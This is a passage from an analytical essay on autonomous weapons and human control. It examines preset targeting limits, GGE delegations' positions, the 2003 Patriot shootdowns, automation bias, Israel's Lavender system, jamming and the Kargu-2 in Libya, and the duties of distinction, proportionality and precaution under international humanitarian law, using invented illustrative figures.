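Limits on targets, area and time do little if the munition can change them. Finland's mission framework therefore requires human approval for substantial changes. Moyes wanted target profiles to stay fixed once the weapon is in use. The ICRC takes a stricter view of weapons whose machine learning changes how they work after the attack has begun. It thinks they would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in all circumstances, because the user could not foresee where and how they would apply force.

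A rule of this kind still lets the munition choose its route and the order in which it examines vehicles. Its weakness is that small changes can add up. Suppose the munition may extend its search by five minutes without human approval, because five minutes is not considered substantial. After five extensions, the flight has lasted 65 minutes instead of 40, and the chance that the scene has changed has risen from 28% to 42%.

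A ban on all changes to the preset limits is too strict, because it also stops the munition from excluding part of its attack area when a bus arrives there. It would be safer to let the software remove targets, shrink the area or shorten the time on its own, but never add targets or extend the area or time.

Whether a weapon may change its target can depend more on the user's policy than on the hardware. Sari reports that the manufacturer of the SPICE-250, the guided bomb that learns target types before a strike, was asked what happens if the bomb cannot find the target a pilot assigned. The manufacturer answered that any attack on a secondary target would depend on the user's policy and rules of engagement, and that automatic selection of a secondary target might be a future upgrade. With that upgrade, two air forces could use the same bomb under very different rules, and an inspector who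 took the bomb apart might not be able to tell which rules applied.

### The decision to activate

Two Dutch government advisory bodies, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on public international law, concluded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) that when a weapon is autonomous, the decisive moment in the decision to use force moves from just before the engagement to the weapon's deployment and activation. The commander must therefore know how likely the weapon is to misinterpret sensor data, whether its settings could result in false targets, and under what conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. A commander who deploys it in an unsuitable situation can be held accountable.

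The person who activates the weapon can also use recent information about the place, which the engineers never had. If the munition never overlooks a tank and scouts have seen one heading for the crossing, the strip will contain one correct match and an average of 0.2 false matches, so about one match in six would be wrong. If the commander instead launches the same munition over the same strip on a hunch, with only a one-in-ten chance that a tank will appear, two matches in three would be wrong. An autonomous weapon's good record may therefore depend heavily on the scouting done before launch.

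But the commander cannot judge a vehicle that has not arrived. The ICRC wants users, when they activate the weapon, to assess every possible strike across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It accepts that this is feasible only under strict limits. Sari objects that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon will hit, and no such object exists at launch, so nobody can complete the verification then.

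### The Harpy and the "wider loop"

The Harpy relies on limits set in advance more than almost any other weapon in service. According to AIV and CAVV, people set the target type, search area and search time beforehand and cannot stop the attack afterwards. Sari cites a report that the Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles after launch. An ordinary anti-radar missile has only a short flight to find its target once a person has directed it.

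The Harpy's chance of a false match is probably tiny unless the enemy plants a decoy transmitter or someone loads the wrong signatures into the library. Its receiver detects the feature that puts an object in the target category, the signal of a hostile air-defence radar, which tractors and ambulances do not emit.

The Harpy does much less well on ageing. At the invented rate of 0.5 changes an hour, the chance that something relevant has changed after two and a half hours is 71%. A radar is a more stable target than most, but its surroundings can still change. If a mobile radar is driven into a village square and keeps transmitting, it still matches the target profile perfectly, and the Harpy's receiver cannot detect the village.

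CNAS (2014), an American think tank, reported that the Harpy was then the only loitering weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked what it found, and thought it curious that there were not more. The Harpy is still unusual. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The record of these weapons is therefore little evidence of how well limits set in advance would work by themselves on an inhabited riverbank. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, see loitering weapons as problematic precedents for human control.

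The Dutch answer to this concern is the "wider loop", the whole targeting process in which people formulate objectives, choose types of target and weapons, plan the mission and consider the consequences for civilians. AIV and CAVV used "narrow loop" for the steps in which the weapon itself selects and engages a target. They wrote that the weapon does not really make decisions, because it only follows human rules in response to sensor signals.

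Several researchers have supported parts of this view. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, observed that the debate usually focuses on the operator and the weapon during its use. CNA expected human control to be most effective when people exercise it over the entire targeting process. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that even an unsupervised weapon can extend its user's will, and so remain under meaningful human control.

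Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), however, count the Dutch approach among the overly permissive ones, and theirs is the stronger argument. The same people can do the same planning for a fifteen-minute flight and a four-hour flight, and the wider loop is equally complete in both, but the chance that the scene has changed is 12% in the first and 86% in the second. The wider loop concept correctly identifies where people exercise control but does not measure how much control they have. AIV and CAVV recognised that uncertainty is less of a problem where only military targets are present, but they set no limit and left the commander to weigh this.

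### What delegations said about timing on 28 May 2025

In an online GGE consultation on 28 May 2025, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether compliance with IHL always requires direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand. He also asked which circumstances should determine how much control is necessary and when. The answers appear in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), published by Reaching Critical Will.

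It helps to compare the answers for a fifteen-minute flight and a four-hour flight over the twenty square kilometres. In both cases, the radio is off and the commander has looked at the riverbank just before launch.

Germany said that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages a target. Both flights seem to meet this standard, because Germany set no limit on how long before. Australia agreed that control need not happen at the same time as selection and engagement, and added that the level of control depends on the context and the type of weapon. Australia could therefore object to the four-hour flight, but it did not say how long a flight would be too long.

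France was more specific. It considered control essential in the earlier phases, when people program the system and limit its mission in time, space and objectives, and said that compliance with IHL would depend on the quality of this framework. A framework with a 9.5% chance of a wrongful match is better than one with 18%, so France's approach at least gives planners something to improve. France also thought that some situations would require more direct control during use, such as deactivating the weapon where necessary and feasible. The four-hour flight looks like one of these situations, though France might accept a lack of direct control there if it was not feasible.

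Russia listed many of the same measures, including limits on targets, duration and area, but wanted each state to choose its own methods. Under that approach, a state could approve the four-hour flight, and other states would have no standard to hold it to.

Austria wanted control in both the development and the engagement phases. It considered indirect control a different quality of control that does not have to come before the engagement. Neither flight seems to meet Austria's standard, since nobody can influence the munition after launch. That result is right for the four-hour flight beside a busy road, but it seems too strict for the fifteen-minute flight over an empty strip, where a later decision could correct very little.

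Human Rights Watch said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It argued that the value of preset limits depends on how far ahead people set them, which is consistent with the ageing calculation. The person using the weapon has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in surroundings that change quickly. The four-hour flight clearly does not meet the Human Rights Watch standard. The fifteen-minute flight may meet it if the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, because the commander would then have taken a last look at the time of the attack. If "attack" means the strike itself, even fifteen minutes may be too long.

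The ICRC asked for control over the weapon's effects, through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, rather than direct physical control of the weapon at all times. On this approach, the 18% chance of a wrongful match matters as much as the length of the flight, and the commander has to reduce both. The ICRC's proposal would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. With no civilian vehicles in the strip, the expected number of wrongful matches is zero, and the remaining risk is that someone drives in before the flight ends. This is the most convincing answer because it deals with both calculations, but it would rule out using the weapon on most riverbanks with a road and a village.

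Ireland likewise suggested that systems on the open sea, where there are few civilians, might need less direct control than those in towns. Human Rights Watch doubted that this distinction would last. It argued that once a weapon exists, it is likely to spread or be misused, so an army that buys a munition for empty terrain may well use it over a village.

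## Control after activation, and when it fails

An operator who can still see the target area while the munition circles can act on facts that nobody knew at launch. Control after activation is therefore the obvious way to correct a judgement that is out of date. But it is harder than it looks, because the operator has to respond correctly within seconds, often after hours in which nothing happened.

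### Approving, supervising and recalling

Under both approval (a human in the loop) and supervision (a human on the loop), the munition transmits a picture when it matches a vehicle. Under approval it then circles until the operator answers, whereas under supervision it does not wait. Recall orders the munition home, and deactivation makes it disarm itself. Either one ends the whole mission instead of one attack, and the operator need not know which vehicle the munition was about to hit.

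The three controls differ most when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, overload or a dead radio.

| Late control | If the operator does nothing | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | No attack | No attack |
| Supervising with a power to stop | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead, unless the designers made the weapon break off |
| Recalling or deactivating | The mission continues | The mission continues until a preset limit ends it |

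The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. The ICRC calls supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon absolute minimum requirements, but "no panacea".

Operators also need the authority to reject a target themselves. If they must phone a superior first, time may run out during the call. If superiors complain about every tank that escapes but never ask about tractors hit by mistake, operators will learn to let the attack proceed.

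Approval requires the most awareness, since the operator has to judge a particular vehicle. Recall requires much less, because a commander who hears that a ceasefire has begun can call back ten munitions without looking at a screen.

### The time budget

An operator can stop an attack only if

time from the alert to the last moment to abort > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit

Suppose the army also has an air-defence system beside the river crossing, which shoots down incoming missiles unless the operator aborts. The figures here are invented. A missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on the radar 15 kilometres away, so it will arrive in 50 seconds. The system spends the first 10 seconds tracking and classifying the object before it raises an alert, and an abort order in the last 5 seconds would come too late, so the operator has 35 seconds to decide whether to abort.

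If the operator takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 4 to understand it and 2 to decide, and the order takes 1 second to reach the launcher, responding to one alert takes 10 seconds, well within the time available.

Eight simultaneous alerts take 80 seconds to review. The operator can review only three in the 35 seconds available, and nobody reviews the other five. If the system needs approval to fire, those five objects get through, and any that are missiles hit the crossing. If it fires unless someone objects, it shoots at all five, even if one is a friendly aircraft.

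Three operators could cover the eight alerts if they divided them well. A radar that detected the missiles at 28.5 kilometres would give one operator the full 80 seconds. Faster missiles would leave less time. If a single missile flew at 600 metres per second, the operator would have exactly 10 seconds, with no margin.

The river munition attacks slower targets, so its designers have more choice over how much time the operator gets. If it dives from a kilometre away at 80 metres per second as soon as it selects a vehicle, the dive lasts 12.5 seconds. After subtracting 2 seconds for the abort limit, the operator has 10.5 seconds, barely enough for one decision. But the designers could make the munition circle for thirty seconds after each match. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in that time, and the camera can usually follow it. During the delay, the tank may reach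 a wood or its crew may shoot the munition down. Still, designers and commanders largely choose how much time an operator has against ground vehicles, whereas an air-defence crew has to accept the speed of the incoming missile.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense.

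*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, an operator supervises, and the Patriot fires unless the operator halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely.

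Iraq was an extreme case of this. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Patriots engaged all nine and probably stopped every one. They also shot at two friendly aircraft. That is only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but it is also two of their eleven engagements, and a crew looking at an alert needs to know the second figure.

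The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The computer's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification transponder probably had a power fault that the crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

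The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, six times the ten seconds in the worked example, so they probably had enough time. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In effect the target profile was too loose, and the crew had very little information to check the computer's classification against. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

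After this, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The F-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then turned on its own seeker, which detected the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

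So the added safeguard failed because the person using it did not know or did not remember what the order would do in that mode. An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley thought unwarranted. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

The US Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. This made another mistake less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a distant controller to answer a request in time. In Hawley's view, the decision took the Patriot out of the fight, and only luck kept the Iraqis from having more missiles to launch.

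The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley is much less hopeful about what operators can do, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then taking over in an emergency. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the 1991 Gulf War the Army had also cut the crews' training and experience, though a more automated system usually needs more of both. Hawley concludes that a system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules on human control require.

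Both are partly right. More operator control would have helped the Tornado if the Patriot crew had also had a working link and permission to doubt the computer. Without those, giving operators a larger formal role would have changed little. Hawley also accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who distrust the system and hold it back would lose the battle.

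### Automation bias

The Patriot crews' trust in their computer is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice. An operator who lets the munition dive on an ambulance because the software labelled it a fighting vehicle makes an error of commission.

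Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future officers are prone to automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers count how often participants abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and trusted the algorithm more appropriately, than 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task earlier.

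This is decent evidence that military education helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of person who goes to West Point. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and the survey typically took twelve minutes, so it provides little evidence of how someone would perform in the twentieth hour of a watch. Although the cadets did better than the public, they may not have done well enough to supervise a weapon. The design may also have made everyone's results look better than they would be in practice, because participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice, whereas an operator at the river would see the vehicle with the software's label already on it.

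Better software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The river munition makes an average of 0.2 wrongful matches per mission among the strip's hundred civilian vehicles. If an operator catches 70% of these, an average of 0.06 wrongful strikes remain. If engineers then halve the software's error rate to one in a thousand, but the operator sees fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches only 40%, the average is still 100 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.06. These catch rates are invented, but any estimate of the combined benefit of better software and a human check should account for how they interact.

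The evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, cites one experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely on it less. The effect may depend on the task, so allowing more time may not be enough to correct automation bias.

The effort needed to correct a system seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is very different from approving attacks, but the lesson is easy to apply to a control panel. Rejecting a target should take no more keystrokes,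 forms or explanations than accepting one.

People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The value of adding a human at the end of the sequence depends on the human making different mistakes from the machine, and fewer of them.

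### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Israel's Lavender system helped intelligence officers choose people to attack in Gaza, but humans authorised the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. In theory, human approval of every attack is the strongest of the late controls.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, how that approval worked early in the war. According to the main passage, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to make sure the target was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to a hundred and at one point listed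 as many as 37,000 people. The sources said officers knew Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account.

The Israeli military disputed this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The reply describes what the rules required, while the sources described what they did, so both could be true. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They interpret later reporting as showing that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Abraham's publication, +972 Magazine, has stood by its account. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, which it published, repeats that officers admitted to spending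 20 seconds on a sign-off.

The length of the review is therefore uncertain. But if the officers' account is accurate, a longer review would not have helped much, because they were checking whether the target was male. If the 90% figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. Checking their sex would remove the women among them, but not the men whom the software had confused with militants.

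The shortage of time was also different from the Patriot crew's, because no incoming missile forced the reviewers to spend only 20 seconds on each name. Reviewing 37,000 names at that speed takes one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, and an army could assign 26 people to finish the work in a month of eight-hour days. Ten minutes may still be too little for a decision to kill someone.

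Commanders can also relax the standard that reviewers apply. People familiar with Israeli practice told the NZ Herald that the military had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and some argued that automation made this possible by making it easy to generate targets quickly, including low-ranking militants. If so, a careful reviewer would still have approved many of the strikes, because the rules allowed them. Operators have the authority to refuse strikes that are mistakes under the policy, but they can seldom refuse to apply the policy itself.

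The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow elsewhere. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using the Maven targeting software needed twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. If the number of targets stays the same, each person must consider a hundred times as many.

### What jamming does to late control

A drone's radio link carries pictures to the operator and commands back. A jammer blocks one or both with noise. An operator who loses only the pictures can still order an abort but does not know when to. If only the commands are blocked, the operator may watch the munition dive on an ambulance and be unable to stop it.

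Jamming also gives armies a reason to abandon late control, since a munition that has to wait for approval can't attack when its link is jammed. ICRAC argued in 2019 that designers should make weapons incapable of operating without meaningful human control. A supervised munition built that way would have to break off its attack when it lost its link. This is the safest default for people on the ground, but armies that expect heavy jamming are the least likely to accept it.

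On some small attack drones in Ukraine, the pilot flies by video, finds a vehicle and locks the drone's software onto it. The software then follows the vehicle's image and steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest and hills or buildings block the signal. Engineers call this terminal guidance. Other drones unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

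A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon as long as it attacks only the vehicle its pilot chose. The pilot can no longer abort the attack, but has already selected the target using a live picture. If the unsupervised last 500 metres take 20 seconds, the chance of a relevant change in that time is about 0.3%, at the rate used earlier for the riverbank of one change every two hours. For a munition that flies alone for forty minutes, the chance is 28%. Losing the link after a person has picked the target is therefore much less serious than losing it before.

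This holds only while the software stays on the right vehicle. If the tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out the other side, the tracker may switch to the tractor. Designers must also decide what the drone does when it loses its target. If the drone crashes into an empty field, the pilot's choice still governs the attack. If it looks for another vehicle that resembles a tank, it has begun to select targets. A software update could turn the first kind of drone into the second. According to Creutz, the war in Ukraine makes it increasingly evident that human oversight is shrinking in some weapons. Terminal guidance fits that description, but it is far from a drone that finds and selects its own targets.

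### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 attack allegedly took place in 2020, during the defeat of forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

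The panel did establish that Turkey had sent Kargu-2 munitions to Libya in breach of the embargo. It also reported that electronic jamming there had neutralised the drones of Haftar's forces. This illustrates the military case for autonomy, since the jammed drones had depended on a communications link.

The panel established much less about autonomous killing. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft hit the convoys. The panel identified no specific Kargu-2 strike by date, place or victim. A munition that can attack without a link to its operator can still fly with an operator watching. The panel's account of the fighting also drew partly on confidential sources and social media, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

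The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise noted that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the manufacturer's denial that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously at all. This contradicts the panel on capability, though the manufacturer has obvious reasons to deny it. The fairest reading is that an autonomous attack on people may have happened in Libya, but nobody has publicly shown that it did.

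Better evidence would be hard to get. Investigators can identify the munition from its wreckage, but they probably can't tell whether someone was watching the video and chose not to press the abort key. For that they would need the link records or the operator's testimony, and the army that launched the munition has both.

The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the side Turkey supported. No one disputes that the Harpy can find and attack a radar without an operator, but the Kargu-2 became the famous case, presumably because its supposed targets were people.

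### Which late controls can make up for weak early ones

Requiring an operator's approval before a strike can compensate for a loose target profile or outdated information about the target area. The operator needs a live view, some information that the software did not use, enough time to decide, and the freedom to refuse. If the enemy jams the link, a weapon that needs approval does not strike, which is safer for people near the target. But if an air defence system waits for approval that cannot arrive, the town it protects may be hit.

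Supervision is a weaker remedy. A supervisor can catch an occasional false match, but one who is distracted or overloaded lets every attack through. If the communications link is jammed, every attack also goes through unless the weapon breaks off on its own. Recall can shorten a mission that planners made too long, or stop it when a ceasefire begins. It will rarely save the ambulance, because nobody orders a recall until they know something is wrong, and a 12.5-second dive leaves little time to find out.

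All three work badly when the early limits are so weak that they produce too many alerts. Suppose one operator approves attacks for ten munitions, each searching its own strip of 20 square kilometres for forty minutes. With the profile used so far, the expected number of false matches across all ten munitions is two. If there are also ten tanks, the operator has twelve alerts to judge, which takes six minutes at 30 seconds each.

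If careless planners make each strip ten times as large and use a profile that matches ten times as many civilian vehicles, the munitions produce about 200 false matches along with the ten real ones. The operator then needs 105 minutes to judge them all, in a forty-minute mission. More operators would ease the time shortage, but each would still see about twenty civilian vehicles for every tank. Late control can correct only a small number of errors, so people have to keep the number small before launch.

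If the munition attacks without approval and either has no link or may lose it without breaking off, an operator can't be relied on to make up for weak limits set before activation. The target profile, the strip and the forty minutes must be safe enough on their own. Planners who expect jamming should set them as if no operator will be watching, even when one is at the screen.

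## What the law of armed conflict requires when no human intervenes

When the river-crossing munition flies with its radio off, its users must meet all their legal duties before launch, unless the law allows software to meet some of them afterwards. Some duties are easy to meet this early, such as legal review of the weapon, which lawyers can complete years before anyone uses it. But a soldier may surrender ten seconds before the strike, and a commander cannot know that at launch, forty minutes earlier.

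The duties are in Additional Protocol I. Most of them are also customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, so they bind even states that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States. The ICRC matches Article 57 of the protocol, on precautions, with customary rules 15 to 21.

| Rule | Who must judge | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction: Articles 48, 51 and 52 (customary rules 1 and 7) | Whoever plans, orders or carries out the attack | Up to the strike | What the target is and how the enemy is using it |
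| Surrender and wounds: Article 41 (rule 47) | Whoever attacks | At the strike | What the person is doing and whether they can still fight |
| Proportionality: Articles 51 and 57 (rules 14 and 18) | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | Before launch, and again if the facts change | Expected civilian harm and expected military advantage |
| Other precautions: Article 57 (rules 15–17, 20 and 21) | Mostly those who plan or decide upon the attack | From planning onwards | Everything they can reasonably find out |
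| Cancelling or suspending: Article 57(2)(b) (rule 19) | Anyone with the authority and the means to stop the attack | Until the strike | Whatever becomes apparent |
| Weapons review: Article 36 (customary status disputed) | The state | When it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon | Test results and intended uses |

### Distinction, surrender and the wounded

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. It is therefore safer to approve tanks as targets in advance than buildings whose use may change.

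Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, holds that a commander may launch an attack only once convinced, on all the available information, that the target is military. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. One of Quéguiner's examples is the American attempt to kill Iraqi leaders in 2003 by tracking their satellite phones. The evidence was indirect, because a phone may change hands before the bomb arrives. A target profile relies on similarly indirect evidence, such as tracks and a hot engine.

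The commander at the river must be convinced, before the weapon finds a match, that the target will be military. The law sets no permitted error rate. But a commander who launches on a hunch, as in the earlier example, should expect a match to be more likely a civilian vehicle than a tank, and so cannot be convinced that the target is military.

A judgement made before activation can therefore satisfy the rule on distinction if the type of target stays military, the target profile describes it well and little else nearby resembles it. A warship on the open sea meets all three conditions.

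People are much harder to judge in advance. Article 41 protects anyone who is surrendering, or who is too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they neither fight nor try to escape. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, "out of the fight". The protection covers anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. It makes more sense to base "should" on what a careful attacker would have arranged to see than on what the attacker could see at that moment, because otherwise an army could avoid the duty to spare these people by not looking.

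On that reading, a munition that targets soldiers on foot needs either an operator with a live picture or software that reliably recognises surrender and injury. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that several states doubt such software is possible. These states think it would be hard to find measurable signs that distinguish active fighters from the wounded, or civilians who have taken up arms from other civilians.

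If no human makes a judgement at any step, no person verifies that the target is lawful. Suppose the headquarters software from the earlier example adds fuel trucks to the target profile and the munition destroys one. The truck may well have been a lawful target, but the army met its duty to verify this only if the software's own check counts as verification.

### Proportionality

The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) explained that planners have to apply precautions first, because they can't work out the expected collateral damage until they have done so. Moving a strike to three in the morning may halve the expected deaths and so change whether it is proportionate.

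The munition may be able to estimate part of the harm by counting the people its heat sensor detects near the target. But the military advantage of destroying one fighting vehicle depends on the enemy's plans, which the camera can't detect. The advantage is large if the enemy is about to cross the river and much smaller if the enemy called off the crossing an hour ago, yet the vehicle looks the same in both cases.

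A commander can still make much of this judgement in advance. Suppose, to use invented figures, the commander decides that destroying one fighting vehicle would justify a risk to at most two civilians, and sets the munition not to attack if it detects more than two people outside the vehicle within forty metres. The commander has then made the value judgement, and the munition only has to count the people it detects.

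For this to work, the limit has to be right for the least valuable vehicle the munition might find, at the least important moment of the flight. The munition will therefore not carry out some strikes that would have been lawful. The method also fails if the sensor cannot count the people at risk, for example because they are in a bus or sheltering in a cellar.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) said in a provisional text that humans must validate the weighing of civilian casualties against military advantage because it is a moral judgement as well as a legal one. A commander who sets the two-person limit for this mission has arguably validated that weighing. If the software learned its limit from records of past strikes and nobody reviewed the result, no human decided how many deaths were acceptable.

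### Precautions and the duty to cancel

Article 57 assigns its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some delegations at the conference that negotiated the protocol thought this wording too vague. Switzerland feared that it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, as Jensen (2020) recounts in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. But most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The phrase therefore covers everyone from headquarters staff to a junior officer in close combat.

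These people can take many precautions before launch. Quéguiner describes how American forces in 2003 tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when the streets were empty. In the 1991 Gulf War, planners advised pilots to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river and not on houses. The munition's planners could likewise choose the hour of the attack and program the direction of the dive. Article 57 also requires them to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar military advantage.

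They must also choose the weapon with civilians in mind. Quéguiner argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use those they already have whenever practically possible. Most legal writers, however, leave the choice to the armed forces. If Quéguiner is right, and a radio link counts as a precaution as precision does, an army that owns munitions with and without a link cannot lawfully use one without a link merely because it is cheaper or needs fewer staff, though expected jamming would be a better reason.

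The duty to cancel or suspend an attack under Article 57(2)(b) applies "if it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but the article does not specify who must act. Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know.

Two of Quéguiner's examples come from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In one, planners began to doubt that a convoy they had already attacked was military. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack when its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the other, a pilot who had already released a weapon at an enemy radar saw a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods, whereas a Harpy sent against the same radar would have continued its attack.

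The speaker at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law described precautions as a continuous duty that sometimes lasts into the attack, but only for people with the authority and practical ability to act. Once a munition with no radio is in the air, nobody has that ability. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, point out that this has been true of projectiles since people first threw rocks. But the munition is out of reach for much longer than a shell. At the rate of change used earlier, the chance that the scene changes is about 0.4% during a shell's thirty-second flight and 28% during the munition's forty minutes in the air.

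Jensen denies that the law requires human judgement in targeting, but holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend its attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors. A munition with no communications link and no software for detecting bystanders would not meet this requirement.

### When civilians arrive after launch

Suppose scouts report at 14:00 that an enemy fighting vehicle is at a checkpoint near the crossing, with nobody else on the road. The villagers left two days ago. The commander reasonably expects no civilian harm and launches the munition, which will search for up to forty minutes. At 14:20 a bus bringing thirty villagers home stops beside the vehicle. A strike would now probably kill about fifteen of them, which is plainly excessive for one fighting vehicle. At 14:25 the munition selects the vehicle, which correctly matches its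 target profile.

The decision at 14:00 was lawful, because the law judges it on the information the commander had or could reasonably have obtained. From 14:20 the attack no longer meets the proportionality rule. Who must stop it depends on who knows about the bus and can still act:

- An operator with a live picture and a working link sees the bus and must abort.
- A scout sees the bus, and headquarters can recall the munition but has no picture. The scout must report it and headquarters must order the recall, with five minutes to do both.
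- A scout sees the bus, but the munition has no link. The problem is apparent to someone who can do nothing about it.
- Nobody sees the bus, so nothing becomes apparent to anyone.

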